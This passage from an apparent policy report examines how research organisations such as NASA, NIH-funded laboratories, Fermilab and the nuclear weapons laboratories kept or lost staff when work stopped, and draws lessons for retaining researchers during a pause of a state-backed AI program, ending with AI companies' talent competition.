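GAO reported that 2,660 of the 4,038 people who left in those two fiscal years took a buyout. NASA's personnel managers estimated that as many as 2,000 people left sooner than they otherwise would have. If so, at least 660 of the buyouts, about a quarter, went to people who would have left at about the same time anyway.

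The buyouts did not reduce NASA's engineering staff disproportionately. Between 1993 and 1995 the number of permanent scientists and engineers fell by about 10%, while the number of technicians fell by 16%. In the first round, NASA refused buyouts to astronauts and senior executives, partly to protect critical skills. But each employee offered a buyout decides whether to take it, and it appeals most to people who are close to retirement or already have another job in view. Retention payments, such as those used at the end of the Shuttle program, reward employees for staying.

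### The departures of 2025

NASA lost more than 4,000 civil servants, about 22% of the total, between March 2025 and January 2026, according to GAO's July 2026 audit, *NASA*. They left under a government-wide drive to reduce the federal workforce. NASA offered early retirement, payments of up to $25,000 and deferred resignation, which put people on paid leave until an agreed departure date. Deferred resignation was by far the most popular option. NASA projected that about 3,870 people would leave through it, according to Flying's *More Than 4,000 Personnel to Leave NASA*.

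The government was offering several months' pay to employees who agreed to leave, so pay was no longer a reason to stay. The departures were voluntary in that employees applied for them. But the president had also proposed cutting NASA's budget by 24% and canceling 19 of its 36 major projects, and many employees must have wondered whether they would have a job if they refused the offer.

Congress then kept the budget roughly level, but the staff had already gone, and GAO concluded that the departures had left NASA's workforce out of balance with its needs. Goddard Space Flight Center, where the president had proposed cancelling six of nine major projects, lost 34% of its civil servants, and Marshall lost 17%. The effect of the proposed cuts can't be separated from that of the buyout offers, but staff at a paused AI program could react the same way to a proposed cancellation, even one that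 later failed.

The effect on projects was less clear. Managers of 25 of the 36 major projects said the losses had affected their projects, usually because the remaining staff had to take over the work of those who left. The program for Orion, the capsule that carries astronauts to the Moon, lost about 10% of its civil servants and had trouble filling several key posts. DAVINCI, a planned mission to Venus, lost leading managers and engineers through deferred resignation and could not replace them that year. It cut back some of its work on reducing technical risks to stay on schedule. Officials said the 2026 budget had allowed it to restore its staffing.

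GAO found only two new delays among the 18 projects in development, each of one month. Officials attributed an experimental aircraft's delay to causes such as software updates and extra ground tests. The other delay affected a radar satellite built with India's space agency and followed a launch failure on a separate Indian mission. Neither delay is evidence that the departures slowed NASA.

It may be too early for such evidence. Most of GAO's project data date from January 2026, when the last people were leaving, and Allwork.Space's *NASA Workforce Cuts Put Major Space Projects At Risk* (2026) reports officials' warning that the full effects could take longer to appear. An earlier staff shortage contributed to a one-year delay in launching the Psyche asteroid mission. In February 2026 NASA announced that it would start hiring again, but the president's next budget request proposed another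 cut of 23%, so anyone considering a job there had reason to doubt how long it would last.

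## What short funding gaps do to research staff

NASA lost its Apollo workforce over several years. Research laboratories can lose people much faster, because a single grant often pays for several of their staff. When the next grant starts a month or two late, some of those people leave American research permanently.

### Late renewals of NIH grants

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's main funder of biomedical research. Its standard project grant, the R01, usually lasts four or five years, after which the scientist in charge can apply to renew it. Even a successful renewal can start late, for instance because Congress has not agreed on a budget. Until the new funding starts, the laboratory has to pay its staff from other money or let them go.

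Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, followed the people who worked in such laboratories. They used university payment records to identify who had worked on each grant, and federal earnings and tax records to find where those people worked later and what they earned. Tax records cover people who leave academia as well as those who stay, whereas people who leave tend to drop out of surveys.

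A grant counted as interrupted if its renewal started more than 30 days after the old grant ended. The comparison group worked in laboratories whose renewals arrived sooner. NIH eventually renewed the grants in both groups, so the comparison does not mix delayed grants with lost ones.

The method, called difference-in-differences, has three steps:

1. Measure how an outcome, such as the share of people without a US job, changed in the interrupted laboratories after the old grant ended.
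2. Measure the change over the same period in the laboratories without an interruption.
3. Subtract the second change from the first.

The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the two groups. The remainder is the effect of the interruption, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. That is plausible when a late federal budget causes the delay, since this has nothing to do with the laboratory. It is less plausible if weak applications take longer to approve, because a laboratory in decline may already have been losing people.

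That second explanation is less likely because Tham and colleagues found an effect only in laboratories that depended on a single R01. If late renewals were mainly a sign of trouble, one would expect some extra departures in laboratories with several grants too, but there were none. The gap in funding itself seems to have caused the departures.

In the single-grant laboratories, an interruption raised the probability that staff were not working in the United States by about 3 percentage points, or 40%. This implies that about 75 of every 1,000 staff would have had no US job without an interruption, and about 105 with one.

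Those who still worked in the United States earned about 20% less than their peers in laboratories without an interruption. Earnings fell most among trainees (graduate students and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts) and other non-faculty staff. Professors were probably safer because universities often guarantee at least part of their salary. The fall in earnings suggests that most people lost their positions and took what work they could find, rather than leaving for better offers.

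### Leaving the country and leaving science

Someone who is not working in the United States may be doing research abroad, studying again or still looking for a job. To separate these cases, Tham and colleagues checked who appeared in the 2020 census and who was still publishing. About half of the people who stopped working in the US because of an interruption seemed to have left the country permanently, and they were 90% less likely to publish in a given year. The effects were even larger for trainees.

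Most of these people had probably stopped doing academic research, though some could still have been working as scientists without publishing, for example at a foreign drug company. The 3-point figure also misses some losses, because a postdoc who left her laboratory to sell insurance in Ohio would count as employed.

Funding delays accounted for only about 5% of the non-employment in the data, so a program that prevented every funding gap would still lose staff for other reasons.

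### Why longer gaps did no more damage

Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than gaps of 30 to 90 days. If people left one by one as the money ran out, more of them should have left during the longer gaps. The result makes more sense if people decide early, while nobody knows how long the gap will last. A postdoc whose contract is about to end has to look for another job whether the renewal is six weeks or six months away.

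Universities sometimes lend a laboratory money until its grant arrives, which they call bridge funding. Ryan Gutenkunst, who heads a biology department at the University of Arizona, says in WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026) that this money has a 90-day window and that going past it is "really bad". His own grant renewal came after two and a half months, when he had already begun planning which staff to cut.

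Both accounts could be right, because bridge funding may protect the people a laboratory most wants to keep while others leave as soon as the renewal is in doubt. Long gaps are also probably less common than short ones, which would make their effect harder to estimate. The study provides little evidence about stops that last for years, because NIH renewed every grant in it.

### Fermilab and Stanford in 2008

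A budget cut in December 2007 stopped part of the work at two large physics laboratories, Fermilab and Stanford's accelerator center, SLAC, while most of their staff kept their jobs. In that respect, the cut resembled an AI pause more than a late grant does.

Fermilab and SLAC had both expected more money. President Bush and Congress had promised large increases for the physical sciences, according to Scientific American. But SLAC's director, Persis Drell, told her staff in a talk quoted in Control Engineering's *Budget cut impacts* that the two sides then disagreed over the Iraq war and total spending. On 17 December, nearly three months into the fiscal year, Congress cut funding for high-energy physics. APS reported that Fermilab would get $320 million, compared with $342 million the year before and the $372 million the administration had requested.

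Congress cut funding for research on a proposed new collider and on superconducting accelerator technology by 75%, and the late decision made the cut worse. A quarter of the year had already passed, so Fermilab had presumably spent most of the reduced budget, and this work came to a standstill, according to Physics Today's *Experiments, jobs cut at DOE labs*. NOvA, a neutrino experiment whose plans 80 Fermilab researchers had been finalizing, lost all its funding just before construction. At SLAC, a major experiment was due to end seven months early.

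*SC 08 Omnibus Impacts*, an official summary of the cuts, estimated that about 250 jobs would be lost at SLAC and 200 at Fermilab, which had about 2,000 employees. SLAC laid off 125 people, according to the blog of Sekula, a physicist who worked there.

Fermilab spread part of the cost across its staff by requiring every employee, from 1 February 2008, to take a week of unpaid leave every two months, a pay cut of 11% to 12%. The rule covered people whose salaries came from special project funds, but not visitors paid by their home institutions. In its answers to employees' questions, Fermilab (2008) said it would instead reclassify holders of H visas, a type of work visa, as part-time employees on 35 hours a week.

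The unpaid leave lasted less than four months. In May the University of Chicago received a $5 million donation for high-energy physics, which supported planning work at Fermilab under an agreement between the two institutions. According to Fermilab Today, the laboratory's director, Pier Oddone, announced on 23 May that the leave would end thanks to the agreement and "a combination of other factors". The donation was less than a quarter of the $22 million fall in the laboratory's budget from the previous year.

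Oddone also offered voluntary layoffs, with compulsory ones to follow if necessary, and about 60 employees accepted. Sekula reports that Fermilab lowered its estimate of layoffs from 200 to 140 because 60 people retired. These may be the same 60 people. They made up about 3% of the staff, but that figure leaves out anyone who resigned, so it doesn't measure how many people left because of the unpaid leave. Fermilab also still had its main accelerator to run, so most of its staff had work to do.

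### Grants frozen or terminated since 2025

The US government interrupted far more research in 2025. NIH terminated 2,291 active grants and withdrew $2.45 billion, according to calculations from public records in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Between February and August, it froze another 1,534 grants partway through, according to CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* (2026). Early-career researchers were among those who lost the most.

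The government also froze money for whole universities. Eos (2026) reports that Harvard sued over a freeze of more than $2 billion in grants. Columbia agreed to pay $200 million and change its hiring and admissions practices to get $400 million back.

Many of these stops turned out to be temporary. NIH reinstated almost 900 grants in June 2025, AIP reported. UW–Madison's *Federal research funding updates* shows that by February 2026 the university had recovered 43 of the 145 grants that the government had terminated or ordered it to stop work on. In a survey of NIH-funded researchers by the health news site STAT, 35% had all their funding restored, 26% had some and 27% had none, according to Healthcare Brew (2026). Staff had to decide what to do before they knew whether their funding would return.

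Even among grants that survived, long payment delays became several times more common, though they still affected only a small minority. NIH usually awards a grant for several years but releases the money annually. WXXI News reports that the share of these annual payments arriving at least 90 days late rose from 0.7% in fiscal years 2021 to 2024 to 3.9% in 2025, and was 2.7% in 2026.

### What scientists said they would do

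In March 2025, more than 75% of the roughly 1,600 scientists who answered a poll by the journal *Nature* said they were considering leaving the United States, according to AAU, an association of research universities. People who were already worried were probably more likely to answer it.

Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, in *Before the Exodus?*, surveyed a narrower group, 916 PhD students and postdocs in biomedical science. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The share likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. The earlier figures seem to rely on respondents' memories, and alarmed people may remember having been more confident than they were.

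Applying for a job takes more effort than answering a survey. In the first quarter of 2025, US scientists submitted nearly a third more applications for jobs abroad than a year earlier, according to a *Nature* analysis that Michigan Public (2026) cites. The rise is considerable, but much smaller than one would expect if three-quarters of scientists were seriously trying to leave.

### Who actually left

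Laboratory heads have reported losing staff. Of 367 NIH-funded researchers in Massachusetts who answered a Boston Globe survey, one-third had laid off staff and more than one in six had lost researchers to institutions abroad, according to Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia*. ITIF reports that in STAT's nationwide survey of about 1,000 grantees, 13% said their laboratories had lost people to other countries. These are shares of laboratories, so a laboratory of 20 that lost one postdoc counts as much as one that lost half its staff. The share of researchers who left must therefore be lower, unless the losses were concentrated in large groups.

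The best figures on actual moves are for new physics PhDs. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) reports where graduates were living the winter after they finished their degree. Among non-citizens, the share abroad rose from 16% for the class of 2023–24 to 29% for the class of 2024–25, the largest one-year increase on record. Among US citizens, it rose from 5% to almost 12% in two years.

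Funding cuts explain only part of this. The survey had no question about why people had moved, and visa policy, which especially affects non-citizens, had changed at the same time. Zhang (2026) reports that the share among citizens had already reached 9% for the class of 2023–24, which Mulvey treats as predating the current administration, so more than half of the rise among citizens came before the cuts. New graduates also move more easily than staff in the middle of a project because they have to find a job anyway.

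Official counts of research staff do not yet show how many people the grant cuts drove out. NCSES's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* (2026) shows a record 69,877 postdocs, but that count is from 2024, which is too early. NASA's count of departures since 2025 is more recent, but the government was paying those people to leave. Measuring the effect of the cuts will probably require tax records like those Tham and colleagues used.

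### When the work stops but the pay continues

A state-backed AI program could keep paying everyone through a pause, so the 3-point rise in the NIH study does not predict the effect of such a pause. In the stay-or-leave condition, a funding gap reduces pay (g), while a pause with guaranteed pay mainly reduces the value of the interim work (m).

In the laboratories with several grants, the other grants gave staff research to do as well as money, so these laboratories don't show whether money alone would keep people. No group in the NIH study kept its full pay but lost its work, which is the situation a paused AI program would create. Some of Fermilab's collider researchers came closer to it in 2008, but only for a few months and on reduced pay.

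Guaranteed pay would prevent the kind of departure that Tham and colleagues measured, in which people leave because their salary is about to end. It would do much less to keep people whom a rival was trying to hire.

The early timing of the NIH departures is more likely to apply to a halted program. If people decide whether to leave in the first weeks, a program would need to promise continued pay no later than the day it announced the pause. It would also need to check how a halt would affect foreign staff, whose right to remain in the country may depend on their jobs.

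## How nuclear weapons laboratories kept staff when testing stopped

The US government has twice halted test explosions, the most important experiments at its nuclear weapons laboratories, while keeping the laboratories open. The first halt lasted from 1958 to 1961, and the second began in 1992. Both times the designers still had jobs, and the government wanted to preserve their skills. This makes the laboratories the closest precedent for a paused AI program. One of them had already survived a harder time in 1945, when the war ended and many of its staff went home.

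### Los Alamos after the war

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs. Many of its scientists had come from universities and companies for the duration of the war, and they began leaving before the end of summer 1945. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* calls this a "mass exodus" and adds that universities trying to rebuild their staffs were offering large salaries.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, tried to preserve the plants and their staff until a permanent arrangement was in place. According to the Department of Energy, his most serious short-term problem was keeping people, particularly at Los Alamos. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, resigned in October 1945, and Groves replaced him with Norris Bradbury, a physicist and naval reserve officer. Bradbury stayed for 25 years, although Agnew and Schreiber recall in *Norris E. Bradbury* that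 the appointment was meant to be temporary, perhaps for only six months.

For more than a year Los Alamos had no formal reason to exist, because Congress had not yet decided who would control atomic energy. Bradbury carried on anyway, and in August 1946 he asked a small group of the laboratory's leaders to draft an interim policy for its work, using comments from the staff. Atomic Archive gives him and a handful of colleagues much of the credit for holding the laboratory together. It's hard to know how much Bradbury himself contributed, since Groves was also determined to keep the laboratory going.

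The people who left Los Alamos after the war had an easy choice, because the war had been their reason for being there and many could return to careers they already had, as the Super Collider's senior designers did. But enough people stayed for the laboratory to recover once it had a mission and a permanent owner. It also helped that no competitor was hiring bomb designers.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

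On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop nuclear testing for one year from 31 October, while it negotiated a test ban with the Soviet Union. He might then extend the suspension a year at a time, so laboratory staff could not know how long it would last.

The laboratories used their ten weeks' notice to test as much as they could. Ogle (1985), in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*, counts 37 detonations in Nevada between 12 September and the deadline, compared with 11 in the earlier plan. One device was still suspended in the air when the deadline passed. Ogle took part in these events as a senior member of Los Alamos's test division.

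After this rush, the test staff had no tests to run. Laboratory leaders soon told the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the laboratories, that people were gradually leaving test work and losing enthusiasm for planning tests that might never happen. Time's *The Atom* describes a frustrating period for the weapons specialists, who could not know whether the country would ever need their rare knowledge again.

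People who moved away from testing work did not necessarily leave the laboratory. Livermore, the second weapons laboratory, in California, was short of staff. In July 1959 its director, Edward Teller, called the moratorium the most important influence on the laboratory's program, but Livermore also had heavy commitments to turn existing designs into usable weapons. It told the Commission that it would need about 80 more people to speed up work on one new type of weapon.

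Some who did leave stayed close to their old work. Frank Shelton, a senior scientist in the Defense Department's test organization, resigned during the moratorium and studied the effects of nuclear weapons at a division of Kaman Aircraft. Shelton (1992) recounts in *Reflections of a Nuclear Weaponeer* that he came back as a contractor when testing resumed in 1961, after about two years away. The government had access to his knowledge throughout that time.

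The laboratories also found other projects for their staff. Livermore studied how to detect underground explosions from the seismic waves they produce, and whether a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Los Alamos worked on detecting high-altitude explosions. It also studied how satellites might detect tests in space, together with Sandia, a laboratory that engineered the non-nuclear parts of weapons. Livermore also had a program called Plowshare, which aimed to use nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation.

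Ogle thought Plowshare could help preserve the ability to test weapons, because it used similar devices and almost the same measurements. Work on detecting nuclear tests drew on the same physics, though its purpose was to make a lasting ban easier to enforce. But the new projects could compete with preparations to resume testing. According to Ogle, by mid-1960 the effort to keep the Nevada site ready for weapons tests had shifted toward seismic detection.

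The organization that ran tests in the Pacific largely disappeared. In August 1959 the government disbanded the scientific group that had managed the technical work there for more than ten years. Ogle thought this may have been the moratorium decision that most damaged the country's ability to test in the atmosphere. The Army's contingent on the Pacific test islands fell from about 1,000 people at the end of 1958 to 20 a year later. A civilian contractor took over some of the Army's duties, so the work shrank less than the headcount did.

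These figures cover the people who ran the tests, so they don't show how many designers left. They also have little to do with attrition. Officials cut the Pacific organization because they expected any future treaty to ban atmospheric tests.

On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing and carried out 45 explosions in 65 days. The United States resumed underground tests before the end of the year and returned to the Pacific in 1962. In his foreword to Ogle's book, John Foster, a former director of Livermore, called the experience "technically agonizing" and very costly. Even so, after a halt of almost three years, the laboratories restarted within months. Ogle regretted the decline of the Pacific site, but he doubted that keeping it open would have led to earlier tests or better information.

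### The safeguard of 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. America's most senior military officers, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed to support it if the government adopted four safeguards. The second safeguard in their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* called for modern laboratories and research programs that would "attract, retain and insure the continued application of our human scientific resources".

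To win the Joint Chiefs' support for a treaty restricting nuclear tests, the government had to retain and keep funding the scientists whose work the treaty restricted. This condition was not part of the treaty, and it set no budget or number of scientists, so nobody could easily tell whether the government had met it.

The 1963 test ban halted the work of specialists in atmospheric tests, but weapons designers could continue testing underground. Foster wrote in 1985 that underground testing preserved only a small fraction of the capability needed to resume atmospheric tests. The laboratories had lost much of this skill through disuse, even though they had stayed busy for 22 years.

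### Stewardship after 1992

In 1992 the United States stopped underground tests as well, and in 1995 President Clinton announced that it would seek a complete ban. The military had also stopped asking for new weapon designs, so the designers lost both their main task and the tests that showed whether their designs worked.

Thousands of weapons remained, and their materials were aging. The Department of Energy, which had taken over the laboratories, gave them the job of keeping those weapons safe and reliable without nuclear tests. This program, called stockpile stewardship, works roughly as follows:

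1. Staff inspect weapons and their materials for signs of aging.
2. Scientists run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, for example to learn how materials behave under shock waves.
3. They combine the results with data from old tests in computer models, which estimate how an aging weapon would perform.
4. Los Alamos and Livermore check each other's conclusions.
5. If a part has deteriorated, engineers produce a replacement, and designers judge whether the weapon will still work with it.

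Gusterson (2005) describes how the designers' work became narrower in scope but more difficult. They no longer created new weapons, and even changing the epoxy in an old one could frighten the team responsible for it. But they also had to devise new experiments and use modern physics to explain test results from the 1950s and 1960s, problems that could occupy a capable physicist for a career.

Stewardship gave staff work to do without waiting for tests to resume. In the stay-or-leave condition, it raised the value of the interim work (m) so much that the chance of a restart (p) mattered much less. The work would also last as long as the country kept its weapons, because weapons continue to age.

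The government planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on the weapons program for ten years, or roughly $260,000 a year for each of the about 17,000 people who worked on it in 1998. That money paid for computers, experimental machines and factories as well as staff.

### What the Chiles Commission found

Congress was worried enough about the workforce to order an independent review by the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), usually called the Chiles Commission after its chairman, retired admiral H. G. Chiles. Its members visited eight laboratories, factories and test sites, met more than 1,000 staff and received 5,733 replies to a survey.

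Employment in the weapons program had fallen by about half from its peak in 1990. The end of the Cold War explains much of this, because the factories no longer had new weapons to build. Total employment at the laboratories, including staff who did other research, fell much less than at the Nevada Test Site.

| Site | Change in total staff, 1993–98 | Left in 1998, excluding retirements and layoffs | Same, staff under 35 |
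|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | −7% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Livermore | −16% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Sandia | −12% | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| Nevada Test Site | −59% | 8.1% | 11.7% |

Very few people were leaving the two design laboratories by choice, although engineers and computer scientists could easily find jobs elsewhere. The figures do not prove that stewardship kept them, because testing had ended six years earlier and anyone who left promptly was already gone. The remaining staff were also mostly middle-aged, which the Commission thought partly explained the low rates. Younger staff rarely left either, but many of them must have joined after 1992, knowing they would never see a test.

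The larger problem was that the laboratories had almost stopped hiring. Between 1993 and 1996, the weapons divisions at Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left. The laboratory's weapons workforce still grew by 13.5% between 1993 and 1998, partly because the laboratory took over some production work. It presumably also moved people in from other programs, which could fill posts but did not supply young designers.

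The Commission reported that a new designer needed at least five years of work alongside experienced ones, and that more than 60% of the designers at Los Alamos and Livermore were between 50 and 65. Yet an appendix to its report lists only 22 of Livermore's 56 designers as over 50. Both figures can be right only if the designers at Los Alamos were much older than those at Livermore or the Commission counted designers in different ways. Only three of Livermore's designers were under 35.

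Managers also listed 43 specialties in which they worried about the small number of skilled people. Ten were at the Nevada Test Site, including the design of high-speed cameras and the control systems that arm and fire a device. The government still wanted to be able to resume testing, and the site's test readiness program had 243 specialists, who were part of the core team for a restart. The site had also had the deepest cuts.

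The Commission recommended a small reserve of former staff, modeled on military reserves, who could return if needed. It had found no plans to recall experts who had moved to other jobs, even when they still worked at the same site. An AI program could keep a list of former staff at little cost, but those who had joined a rival might be unwilling or legally unable to return.

Staff told the Commission that they doubted the government's commitment to the weapons program, the future of their own site and the security of their own jobs. In the survey, they ranked job security, challenging work and benefits as the three most important features of a job. Salary was not among them. But the survey reached only people who had stayed, and some university placement officers said that very high salaries had become more important to students than interesting work.

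Later reviews disagreed about how serious the problem was. In February 2001 the Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2001) reported "deep morale and personnel problems". Four years later, GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005) judged the contractors' methods of recruiting and keeping critical staff generally effective. Both could be right, because morale can be poor while few people resign. Concern persisted, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a later task force under Chiles wanted agencies to exchange staff so that the remaining talent would stay in the field.

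### What retiring designers take with them

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used historical records and designers' recollections to study how much weapons design depends on tacit knowledge. They argue that if design stops and the designers have no successors to teach, nuclear weapons will in an important but limited sense have been "uninvented". People who tried to build them again would still have the documents but would have to rediscover some of what the designers had known, which would be more like inventing than copying.

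Their argument rests partly on the Manhattan Project. In an article in The Independent, they recall that the project's physicists expected the main difficulty to be making enough plutonium or enriched uranium. The future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

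A weapons designer has to judge such things as whether a small change in a part matters. Documents record earlier choices and test results, but they may not explain how an experienced person recognized that a calculation looked wrong. Testing also corrected bad judgment. The Chiles Commission noted that a nuclear test used to be the main way to show that a designer's training had succeeded. Los Alamos had started a course for new designers in 1996 but had no measure of whether it worked.

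The loss is slow because older designers can teach for as long as they remain. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the physicist Joyce Guzik, who joined its staff in 1989, as part of the last generation to train in nuclear testing. Anyone who started that year and stayed had 37 years of service by 2026. Stewardship kept some of these people long enough to train successors, but the successors could not test weapons themselves.

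It's hard to know how much knowledge has been lost. Designers have reason to think their judgment irreplaceable, and modern computers may make up for some of the loss. A nuclear test would be the most direct way to find out. Maintaining a weapon gives little practice in designing one, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) worries that staff are not exercising the skills needed to develop new warheads. MacKenzie and Spinardi make a similar point.

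The laboratories may have recovered so well in 1961 because they had stopped testing for less than three years and kept designing weapons throughout. An AI pause that banned large training runs but allowed small experiments would resemble that moratorium more than the years after 1992, because researchers could still practice part of their craft.

### Retention as an argument for money

Critics have long suspected that the need to keep scientists became an argument for large budgets. If the country needs experts, and experts stay only for ambitious projects, the laboratories can present almost any cut as a threat to national security. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Livermore, made a related objection when the United States still had about 10,400 weapons in operational condition. It accepted that someone had to keep the weapons safe but insisted that this work not impede disarmament.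 The Union of Concerned Scientists questioned whether the government needed some of its planned weapons facilities and whether others were the right size.

The Chiles Commission supported giving hiring higher priority and committing funding for several years, but some of its findings help the critics' case. It called the weapons complex oversized. It also found that the directors of the three laboratories classed everyone in their weapons programs, about 6,800 people, as specialists who could be trained only through experience in the program, so their count did not identify a core team. The factories and the test site put only about 2,200 of their 10,400 weapons staff in that category, though part of the difference arises because the factories included administrative staff in their counts and the laboratories did not.

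Some of the people who warned of shortages were not neutral either. Foster chaired the 2001 panel, and its members included Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. They knew the laboratories well but were also likely to sympathize with them.

The laboratories' directors replied that their scientists, engineers and technicians all needed knowledge they could gain only on the job. They also told the Commission that the weapons program had to draw on a broad base of other research. Without tests, the country's confidence in its weapons depended more on the judgment of the people who examined them.

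This is a good argument for keeping expert staff as long as the country keeps the weapons, but it doesn't show how many experts are enough. The government would face the same problem with a paused AI program, whose managers would have a strong incentive to describe all their researchers as indispensable. It would need outside reviewers who understood the work but had nothing to gain from a larger budget.

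### Why AI researchers would be harder to keep

A nuclear weapons designer had very few legal employers. Los Alamos and Livermore could hire from each other, but private companies could not design their own bombs, and working for a foreign government would usually have been a crime. Some people might have done so anyway, which is why the United States helped pay former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. Most American designers had to give up their specialty if they left, whereas an AI researcher in a unilateral pause could continue the same work at an employer that had not paused.

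Secrecy made it harder for designers to leave, because they could not show their classified work to a prospective employer or take it to a new one. It also made them harder to replace. Only US citizens could do the work, and between a third and two-fifths of graduate students in many of the relevant subjects were foreign. Some recruits spent long periods on unrelated tasks while they waited for a security clearance. An AI program that copied these rules might lose fewer ideas to competitors, but it would shut out many of the people it wanted to hire.

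Weapons designers could also plan long careers, because the same weapons stayed in service for decades and a designer's knowledge remained useful. AI methods change much faster, so a researcher who spent two years away from large training runs might return with outdated skills. AI safety work would be the obvious equivalent of stewardship, but staff might see it as temporary if they expected to return to capability research when the pause ended.

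The weapons laboratories' computing staff are probably a better comparison for AI researchers than the weapons designers are. Both groups worked for the same institutions on the same mission, but the computing staff could legally take their skills to any technology company. In 1998 the average starting salary offered to computer science graduates rose by 12%. Several of the sites the Chiles Commission visited reported higher turnover in the most competitive fields, particularly information technology and materials science, and some had already raised pay in those fields to keep people.

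## Where AI researchers could go during a pause

AI researchers often change employers even without a pause, and many go straight to a competitor. The main American employers at the frontier are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta (owner of Facebook), and they constantly hire from one another. If a program paused alone, these companies' offers would largely determine its staff's outside option (o in the stay-or-leave condition).

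### How often researchers change laboratories

Zeki Data, a British company, used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that 60% of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months joined three direct rivals: 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Others founded start-ups. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

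SignalFire, a venture capital firm, counted how many employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still with the company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The table shows these figures alongside Zeki's count of people hired for each one who left.

| Company | Still there after two years | Implied loss per year | Hires per departure |
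|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

The yearly losses are higher than the 2% who left Los Alamos by choice in 1998 and the roughly 9% a year that SignalFire (2026) found among engineers at large technology companies. These comparisons are loose because the two-year figures cover recent hires, who tend to leave sooner than long-serving staff, and presumably include dismissals. The figures also predate Meta's recruiting drive of mid-2025. Hires per departure depend heavily on growth, so Anthropic's figure partly reflects a research staff that was growing by about 152% a year.

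SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. The firm noted that some of this was to be expected, because Anthropic was new and DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving staff. Even so, the figures suggest a paused developer would lose people mainly to whichever rival was most attractive at the time.

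About two people joined DeepMind for each one who left, so it would have gained more language-model specialists than it lost, even though they made up 15.6% of the people who joined and 19.2% of those who left. Zeki reports a net loss of this expertise because it compares those percentages. During a pause, DeepMind would probably hire far fewer people, and the same departures would shrink the team.

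Moderate attrition can also break up a team over several years. The 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, had 29 authors, and 13 of them, nearly half, have left DeepMind in the five years since. That is about 11% a year, no more than SignalFire's figures imply for Anthropic.

### The letter of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the remaining directors reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Star's *Nearly all of OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft* (2023) reports that they threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. The letter said Microsoft had promised positions for every employee,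 according to SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*.

Altman returned within days, so the staff never had to carry out their threat to resign, and how many would have done so is unknown. Signing was much easier than resigning, especially once most colleagues had signed. The dispute was also about who should lead the company and had nothing to do with halting research. If a leader the staff trusted had announced a pause, the same loyalty might have kept them in place.

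The letter does show how quickly a whole staff can organize when one employer offers to take everyone. Moving together also changes the stay-or-leave calculation. An engineer who leaves alone gives up her team and her part in a future restart, but if the whole team leaves with her, she keeps the team, and anyone who stays behind has little left to restart.

### OpenAI's week off in 2025

In mid-2025 Meta was recruiting for a new group that would try to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. *"I'll Fight to Keep Every One of You"* (Ngo, 2025), an article in Entrepreneur, cites reports that Meta had hired eight OpenAI employees in two weeks. On 28 June OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, sent staff a memo, which Wired obtained, saying he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". Chen promised to adjust pay and said that he and Sam Altman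 were working around the clock to talk to people with offers.

OpenAI was about to close for a week to let its staff rest. TechRepublic's *‘Not Sitting Idly By’* reports that executives warned in a memo that Meta might use the break to approach employees and rush them into a decision. Some accounts attribute this warning to Chen, but the memo also contained messages from seven other executives, according to The Decoder. OpenAI closed anyway, and Gizmodo called the closure a "strategic retreat" in a war for talent.

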